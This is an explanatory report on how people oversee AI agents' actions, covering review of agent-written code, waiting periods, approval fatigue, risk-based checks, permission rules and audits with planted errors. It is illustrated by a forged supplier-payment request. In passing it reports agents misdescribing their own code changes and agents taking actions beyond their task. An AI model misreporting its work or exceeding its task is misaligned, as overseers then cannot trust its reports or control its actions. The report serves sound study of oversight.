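Code review resembles overseeing agents more closely than lie detection or X-ray screening does, but the experiments mostly used code written by people. A reviewer can ask a human colleague why a line is there and learn something from a hesitant answer. Agents also explain their changes, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents sometimes misdescribe what they changed. The reviewer therefore has to check an agent's description against the code instead of using the description as a guide.

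A human author usually makes the sort of mistakes that the reviewer also makes and knows how to look for. AI agents can make different mistakes, and RLHF can remove the familiar signs of a bad program. This weakens the case for using cues from ordinary code review to check agents' work, but it does not affect procedures such as deliberately causing an error and reading the log.

Before agents, developers fixed roughly half of their own defects, and they mostly attributed this to feeling responsible for their code. Agents' terms of service make the user legally responsible for the code an agent writes, but other research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. The person who approves an agent's change may therefore be the only one accountable for it and still not feel like its author.

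The greatest difference may be the amount of code. Suppose a team that used to merge 100 changes written by humans each week now merges 300 written by agents. At the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the number of each week's changes needing repair within a month would rise from about 2 to 11, and reviewers would have a third of the time for each change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a team that has already gone further. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and nobody on the team fully understands the program.

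The clerk's job is easier than the code reviewer's in one respect, because a change of bank details has only a few common ways of going wrong. The clerk can check for most of them by consulting a contract, a payment record or the supplier. No fixed list can cover every way a program might fail, so expert reviewers have good reason to depart from one. Prescribed actions should therefore work better for the clerk than they have for programmers, though developers can still use them for recurring errors, such as passwords in logs.

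## Does a waiting period before approval improve the decision?

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between when an overseer sees a proposed action and when they may approve it. For example, a company might lock the "approve" button for 24 hours on every change of bank details. Making a clerk wait is simpler than teaching them to do a check, because the payment system can enforce the wait by itself.

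The wait could give the clerk more time to think, let the effect of a persuasive message fade, allow new information to arrive, or reduce the pressure of a false deadline. The experiments on these effects used prediction tasks, medical cases, political conversations and bargaining games, and none involved approving an AI agent's actions.

### More time to think

According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry may stay too close to an AI's answer after seeing it, so more time to review it might help.

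Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a class. After training, each person judged 36 students and saw an AI's prediction for each. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

People disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time on the other 28 students however long they had, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But by the published figures, seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong, and there is little sign that extra time helped people notice. The researchers had chosen the reversed predictions to be errors that people knew enough to recognise.

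The experiment also provides more evidence about hurrying than about waiting, since a pilot had suggested that the task required at least about 10 seconds and that 25 seconds was enough.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues allowed 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. Overall accuracy was no better than when people had about 18 seconds for every student (61.0% compared with 61.5%). The table shows how often people were right when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

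| What people had | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| AI's prediction, 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's prediction, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction, 25 seconds, and a note that the AI was unsure | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction, 25 seconds | 61.8% |

The extra seconds had almost no effect unless people also received the note, which gave them a reason to use the time. No group received the note alone, so it might have worked just as well without the extra time. Even with both, people did much worse than those who never saw the AI's prediction.

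Other researchers have put the wait before the AI's answer. The 30-second wait in *To Trust or to Think* was one of three designs that, on average, reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that a slower response can help people judge an algorithm's accuracy. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the answer took longer. In interviews, people described using the wait to think about the task.

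This is encouraging, but these people could form their own view before an answer influenced them, whereas a clerk usually reads the agent's recommendation first and then waits.

Slowing the agent could also change how much clerks trust it. *Worth the Wait* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an algorithm's predictions when the predictions took longer to appear. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated answers from the same model differently depending on how long the delay was. A delay might therefore make clerks trust the agent more or less without making them better at spotting errors.

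A larger study, in medicine, tested whether people make fewer mistakes when told to be careful. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to 204 junior doctors in Canada. They told the doctors in the first year of the study to work as fast as they could without making mistakes, and those in the second year to be careful and thorough. The second group spent 89 seconds on each case and got 45.0% right, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the first. The doctors were not randomly assigned, but the groups would have had to differ a good deal to hide a large benefit from being careful.

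Wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than correct ones, presumably because hard cases take longer. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of how good a decision is. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes other trials in which slowing down also did not improve accuracy, including one that used cases designed to mislead doctors.

These results are compatible with the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. People who had only 10 seconds could benefit from more time because they already knew how to recognise the error. The doctors had over a minute even when they hurried, and many of them probably lacked knowledge of the disease. Similarly, a clerk who rushes through a queue of requests may catch more errors with a minute for each, but one who has already read a well-forged email properly will probably learn nothing by reading it again the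 next day.

### Persuasion can outlast the wait

A company might have a clerk wait until the next morning to approve a payment, hoping that the many confident reasons in an AI agent's summary will be less persuasive by then. Several follow-up studies have measured how quickly AI persuasion fades.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue with British adults about political issues. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments compared AI with debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

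Some effects fade much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after talking for five minutes to a chatbot about how Republicans think, but only about 21% of that effect remained a week later. Other effects may hardly fade at all. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks as it was at first, though only about 50 people took part.

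Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The study's data page, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, has included correction files since September 2026, so the 20% figure may no longer be exact.

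None of these studies measured people's views after a few hours or a day. A rough calculation can fill the gap by assuming that an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day:

share left after t days = (share left at follow-up)^(t ÷ days to follow-up)

| Length of wait | Share left if 39% lasts 30 days | Share left if 21% lasts 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Over 99% | 99% |
| 1 day | 97% | 80% |
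| 7 days | 80% | 21% |
| 30 days | 39% | 0.1% |

The assumption is probably too simple. If 39% of the effect survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14% in their later experiments. Persuasion seems to fade faster at first, so a day might remove more than the table suggests. A political opinion is also different from a belief about an invoice. Still, a company has no good reason to expect an overnight wait to remove most of the effect.

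The clerk will also probably reread the summary the next day, which could renew any persuasive effect that had faded. To avoid this, a company could at least hide the agent's reasons on the second day and show only the documents.

### Anger, suspicion and false deadlines

People often advise sleeping on a decision because strong feelings pass. Economists have tested this advice with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Many people turn down unfair offers even though this costs them money, and anger seems to be part of the reason.

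In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students in Maastricht played for €10. Half of the second players decided as soon as they saw the offer, and the others first spent about 10 minutes filling in a questionnaire. Nobody accepted an offer of €1 without the delay, but 66% did with it. For offers of €2, acceptance was 16% without the delay and 75% with it. Each version had only 42 second players, and only some of them received low offers, so these percentages are based on few people. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite another study in which a pause increased acceptance, and one in which a tight time limit reduced it.

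A much longer wait had a much smaller effect in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008), an online experiment with 1,250 people. The second players accepted or rejected an offer, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Among those playing for cash, rejections of an unfair split fell from 40 of 94 to 37. Among those playing for tickets in a lottery with €500 prizes, they fell from 31 of 112 to 23, a statistically significant drop.

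One likely reason for the difference is that Grimm and Mengel delayed the first decision, while Oechssler and colleagues let people reconsider a decision. If so, a company should start the wait before the clerk chooses, not after the clerk has clicked "approve". The same concern applies to the right to cancel some purchases under consumer law, which protects only buyers who think again, because the sale stands unless they act. In the online experiment, an email invited everyone to reconsider. About 93% of those with an unfair offer returned to the page, but few changed their answer.

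In both bargaining experiments, waiting made people more likely to accept. That may be sensible for someone angry about a small offer, but an overseer's serious mistake is to accept something bad. A clerk who feels uneasy about an odd request might feel less uneasy the next day without having learned anything. That would change the clerk's criterion without improving sensitivity. No experiment here tested whether suspicion fades as anger seems to, but a clerk could guard against this by writing down what seemed odd before the wait begins.

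A wait is more promising as a defence against false urgency. A thief who writes that an invoice is due on Friday wants the clerk to pay before checking. The 10-second results show that people are worse at resisting an AI's wrong answer when they are hurried. If every change of bank details takes at least a day, the clerk can tell the sender so and doesn't have to decide whether the deadline is real. The rule works only if nobody can waive it for urgent requests, because a thief will claim that the request is urgent.

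Since October 2024, the law has similarly allowed British banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to investigate. A bank that held the payment without investigating would know no more at the end of the delay.

### An empty hold and a hold with a check

Suppose the forged request to change the supplier's bank details and pay £38,000 arrives at 10 a.m. on Thursday, and the invoice is due on Friday.

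If a 24-hour hold requires no checks, the payment system locks the "approve" button until 10 a.m. on Friday and the clerk turns to other work. On Friday the clerk opens the same email and summary, which still look fine. The invoice is now due that day, which adds pressure to approve it. The clerk approves the payment, so the hold has only delayed the theft by a day.

With the other kind of hold, the button stays locked until the clerk has phoned the supplier on the number in the signed contract, asked for its account number and typed it in. Nobody in the supplier's finance office answers on Thursday morning, but at 3 p.m. someone does and reads out an account number that differs from the one in the request. The system flags the mismatch, and the clerk rejects both actions. If nobody had answered by Friday, the button would have stayed locked, and the company would have risked paying a genuine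 invoice late.

Under the formula for diagnostic checks, a 24-hour wait alone doesn't change the odds that a request is bad, because every request passes it, good or bad. If 2% of requests were bad on Thursday, 2% are bad on Friday. In the earlier example, a call to the supplier reduced this to 0.1%.

An empty hold can still help by luck, since the real supplier might call about another order and mention that its bank has not changed. A company can make such a call more likely by telling the supplier about the requested change as soon as the hold begins, using contact details that did not come from the email. A supplier that never asked for a change then has a reason to call. But a lack of reply should not count as confirmation, because the supplier may not have read the message, or a thief may control the mailbox.

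### When a wait is worth having

Waiting for information makes most sense when nobody can undo the action. If an agent renames a folder wrongly, a developer can change the name back, and a day's delay would do more harm than the mistake. If a clerk approves a payment to a thief, the money may be gone within hours, and anything the clerk learns after that comes too late to recover it.

Sometimes a company can delay the effect of an action instead of the approval. For example, when an agent deletes customer records, the system could hide them for 30 days before erasing them. The agent can carry on with its task, and the wait is likely to bring new information because colleagues who use the records will look for them anyway and can notice that they are missing. This would not work for records that people consult once a year, unless someone is assigned to check the list of hidden records before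 the system erases them.

For a payment, the company should decide in advance what check will be done during the wait, who will do it and what result will unlock the approval button. If the supplier answers within ten minutes and the number matches, there is little reason to hold the payment for the rest of the day. A minimum wait is useful mainly when the check takes time, as when the company writes to the supplier's registered address and must allow time for a reply.

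## Which actions deserve which check, and what does it cost?

Checking an action by phoning a supplier takes several minutes, and an AI agent can propose hundreds of actions in a day. A company that wants the same check on every action has to choose a quick check or employ people who do little besides checking. It can prevent more harm in the same amount of time by keeping the slow checks for actions where a mistake would do the most damage.

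### Approval fatigue

People who must approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that the paid testers who refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands overall refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who clicked through fastest may also have reached more prompts.

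Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Experienced users manually approve an agent's actions less often and interrupt it more often. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed.

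That may be true, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They would not interrupt over a duplicate payment that the agent's summary leaves out. The study also found that, on Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

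Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them through the job. They also warn that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee it. A clerk who never opens a contract may forget how to find the clause on bank details, so a few real checks a day may also serve as practice.

Another remedy is to ask users for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode where the user approves the agent's whole plan before it starts. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, but a plan can leave out the detail that matters. For example, "Update the supplier's bank details and pay the invoice" sounds reasonable but omits who owns the new account.

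### What makes a check worth its cost

A check is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the share of bad actions the check catches, L is the loss from a bad action that goes through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a clerk's time costs £30 an hour, so a six-minute call to a supplier costs £3, and the call catches 90% of bad requests. For a payment of £38,000, the call is worth making if more than about 1 request in 11,400 is bad. If the agent has renamed a folder and undoing a mistake would cost £5, a check that takes as long and catches the same share of errors is worth making only if more than two in three renamings are wrong. This calculation leaves out the cost of delays and false alarms, but those costs would have to be enormous to bring the two thresholds close together.

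The loss from a wrong action, L, depends on whether someone can undo the action and whether anyone will notice that it needs undoing. A wrongly filed invoice is easy to move, but if nobody finds it until the tax return is late, the company still pays the penalty.

Anthropic used a scale of this kind to grade harm in coding sessions. An action scored 0 if the user could fully reverse it and it affected only local files, 7 if it did something like delete rows from a live database, and 10 if it did irreversible harm to a whole company, such as by leaking all its source code.

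The table applies the same idea to office work and adds how easily someone can verify the action. The classes are a suggestion, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Agent's action | Can someone undo it? | Likely harm | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a folder | Yes, in minutes | Small | No approval; log the action and inspect a random sample |
| Editing code before release | Yes, if someone notices the error | Small to moderate | Automated tests, then a review of the finished work |
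| Emailing a customer | No | Usually small | A look at the recipient, the attachments and any promise of money |
| Deleting customer records | Only if copies exist | Large | Hide the records for 30 days and assign someone to check the list |
| Paying a new bank account | Rarely | Large | Independent verification every time |
| Signing a contract | Rarely | Large | Expert review, with the agent allowed to draft but not to sign |

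Payments and contracts need different treatment because payments are easier to verify. One phone call can settle who owns an account, but nobody can look up whether a contract is wise. When an action is irreversible and hard to verify, the company may do better to limit the damage than to ask overseers to read more. For example, it can release a software change to 1% of customers first.

An automated check can spare people from reviewing commands that are obviously dangerous. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 937 of 1,053 such commands, and adding the testers' own refusals would have raised the total only to 943. But an automated check may be more likely to miss a payment to a thief, which looks much more ordinary than a command that wipes a disk.

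### The cost of checking 1,000 actions

In the example of 1,000 actions, 20 are bad, and a person who skims them all catches 60% of the bad ones, or 12. At 30 seconds per action, this takes 8.3 hours. Thirty seconds is generous, since the people who approved every action in Yan's simulated day averaged about 8 seconds per action.

Now suppose that 100 of the actions, including 10 of the bad ones, are irreversible. The clerk skims the other 900 and verifies each of these 100 independently, which takes six minutes per action and catches 90% of the bad ones. Six minutes is realistic for a short check, close to the 6.4 minutes a second nurse spent on each drug check in the Sydney hospital.

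| Plan | Hours | Bad actions caught (of 20) | Irreversible bad actions missed | Other bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 8.3 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Verify the 100 irreversible actions, skim the rest | 17.5 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Verify the 100 irreversible actions, ignore the rest | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Verify all 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with skimming everything, the mixed plan takes 9.2 more hours and catches three more bad actions, all irreversible, which is about three hours per catch. Verifying everything would take another 82.5 hours and catch three more, all of which could be undone, at 27.5 hours per catch.

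Verifying the 100 irreversible actions and ignoring the rest catches fewer bad actions than skimming everything, but it may still be the better plan. It misses one irreversible bad action instead of four, though it also misses six more reversible ones and takes under two hours longer.

These hours do not include the time spent handling actions that the clerk rejects. A clerk who skims everything rejects 61 actions, 49 of them good, and handling all 61 at six minutes each adds about six hours.

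The figures also assume that the clerk skims the 900th action as effectively as the first. Suppose fatigue cuts the catch rate for skimming from 60% to 20%, a slightly smaller proportional drop than the one among Anthropic's testers, while verification still catches 90% of bad actions. Skimming everything then catches 4 bad actions, and the mixed plan catches 11.

### When a bad action lands in the wrong class

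The mixed plan depends on sorting the actions correctly. If some of the 10 bad irreversible actions are among the 900 the company treats as routine, they won't be among the 100 it verifies.

| Bad irreversible actions sorted as routine (of 10) | Missed if the clerk skims routine actions | Missed if nobody looks at routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
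| 10 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

If the clerk skims the routine actions, even the worst sorting leaves no more irreversible misses than skimming everything, though the company wastes hours verifying harmless actions. If nobody looks at the routine actions, the plan does worse than skimming everything once the sorting misplaces four of the ten. A company therefore needs to test its sorting before it stops reviewing routine actions.

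Yan measured how often such sorting goes wrong. A language model read descriptions of 120 tools that agents can use and labelled what each one does, such as spending money or deleting data. In a simulation of rules that banned one kind of action at a time, 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked got through. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person lowered this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The error rate may be lower for ordinary tools, since the set deliberately included ambiguous ones, but it may be higher for tools whose descriptions are written to deceive, which the set did not include.

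Overseers can also misclassify an action if they judge it alone. An agent's change to a supplier's bank details should get the check that the next payment deserves. A clerk can retype the old number in seconds, but if nobody notices a wrong number, the money is lost when that payment goes out, perhaps under a rule that lets payments to known suppliers through unchecked.

### Rules that users write in advance

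A company could let users decide in advance which actions the agent may take, instead of having a model sort them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with the simulated day of 18 actions. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the analysis plan was recorded before the data came in.

One group of 34 people decided on every action. Another 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For another 44 people, a model had already sorted the actions. It let eight run and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task.

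| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Share of such actions approved when people were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than those who decided on everything (plausible range 8 to 32 points). They also did not reliably save time, counting the time they spent writing rules. They felt as much in control as the other groups.

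People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead, people approved 133 at that point. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule required people to decide on an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24.

It is unclear why people with "ask" rules approved so much. Those most opposed to a kind of action could ban it, so the prompts went to people more willing to allow it. This could explain the high approval rate but not why the group as a whole blocked less, since bans count as blocked actions. The experiment put no real money or data at risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but found a similar result after excluding them.

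In the group with the model, the model sent people every action that went beyond the task, but they still approved almost half of them. Sending the right actions to a person is not enough if that person only reads the prompt. For a new bank account, a company could replace "ask" with a more specific rule, such as "block unless the number the supplier reads out matches".

"Never" rules can also be too broad. In the experiment, they stopped 31 actions that went beyond the task and 11 that the task required. A ban on reading private information would have stopped no required actions, because all the actions that read it went beyond the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose that ban.

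### Sending uncertain cases to people

Cases could also go to a person based on the AI system's confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when this improves accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

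The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% really were true. If the AI rates a statement at x and decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. The method lets the AI decide when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise sends the case to a person.

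When the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, it could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain about, but still overruled it too often, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much.

| Who decides | Accuracy predicted from the first experiment |
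|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, without its probability | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise, with its probability | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested five designs, including all those in the table except the AI alone. Each design's measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. They also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

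This is good evidence against having people review every case just so that a person is involved. It applies less well to payments, because the analysis treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If an agent assigns a well-calibrated 99% probability that the £38,000 request is genuine, a £3 call still prevents an expected loss of about £342 (0.01 × 0.9 × £38,000).

Calibration is also harder to achieve against a criminal, who writes the forged email to look genuine to both people and machines. It is reasonable to use an AI's confidence to choose which minor, reversible actions a person sees, but a new bank account should still require a call, however confident the AI is.

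### How to tell whether anyone does the checks

A ticked box doesn't show that the clerk did the check. Better evidence is something the clerk could hardly produce without doing it, such as the account number the supplier read out, the name of the person who gave it, and the page of the contract with the phone number. The system should hide the account number the agent gave until the clerk has typed in the supplier's, so that the clerk can't just copy it.

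Even a detailed record does not show how many errors the checks catch. A company can also use the errors it plants to train its clerks to measure this, if it records which ones each clerk missed. Airports do the same with X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags.

A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a clerk's catch rate. If a clerk catches 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If the clerk catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 83–94%. A small team may have to combine several months of results before comparing one check with another.

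Planted errors also test the checks only against the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, the company needs to verify a random sample of approved actions. Bad actions are rare among these, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the checks work. Under the mixed plan, the clerk approves about 940 actions, of which 5 are bad, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of the five more than half the time.

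The company should also count false alarms, by following up rejected actions and recording how many were sound. The share of checks completed is a poor measure, because the Sydney nurses double-checked almost every dose but hardly ever did so independently.

People can stop following a procedure properly even when the stakes are very high. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles to be flown to Louisiana on a bomber. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The rules required several groups to check the missiles, and the Air Force's investigation found failures at each stage. The crew in the storage area did not examine all the missiles, control centre staff did not verify their status, and a navigator inspected only those under one wing, which had dummy warheads. The bomber took off with the nuclear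 warheads, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised they were missing.

People could have caught this mistake by looking at every missile, which took no extra skill. Each group could assume that an earlier one had looked, and that assumption had presumably been right on every previous flight. A clerk who has phoned suppliers 500 times and always heard the expected number is in a similar position. Planted errors help because they give the clerk experience of a mismatch.

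### What the rules require

The EU AI Act sets oversight duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 covers how the provider, usually the developer, must design the system, and Article 26 covers the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

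| Rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Article 14, general duties | Awareness of automation bias, and the power to override or stop the system |
| Article 14, some biometric identification | A specific check: two people must separately verify and confirm the result |
| Article 26 | Competence: deployers must assign people with the necessary training, authority and support |
| Singapore's framework | Human approval at set points, such as before irreversible actions, with training for overseers and audits of their work |

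The awareness duty requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting where people use it. Skitka's simulator evidence also gives little reason to rely on awareness alone, because the only training that clearly reduced errors combined awareness with an order to check every instruction.

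The rule for biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, is much closer to a procedure. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to confirm a match "separately" before anyone acts on it. That wording suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. A false match can do great harm in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, yet an exemption reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lifts the requirement in those areas if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

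None of these duties binds anyone yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the clerk's employer would probably have no duty under these articles even then.

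Regulators will also have trouble judging whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but would need something like planted errors to find out whether staff press the button when they should.

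Singapore's framework comes closest to assigning checks by risk, since it singles out irreversible and high-stakes actions for approval. The company decides what approval involves, so either a phone call to the supplier or a click on an "approve" button could satisfy the framework.
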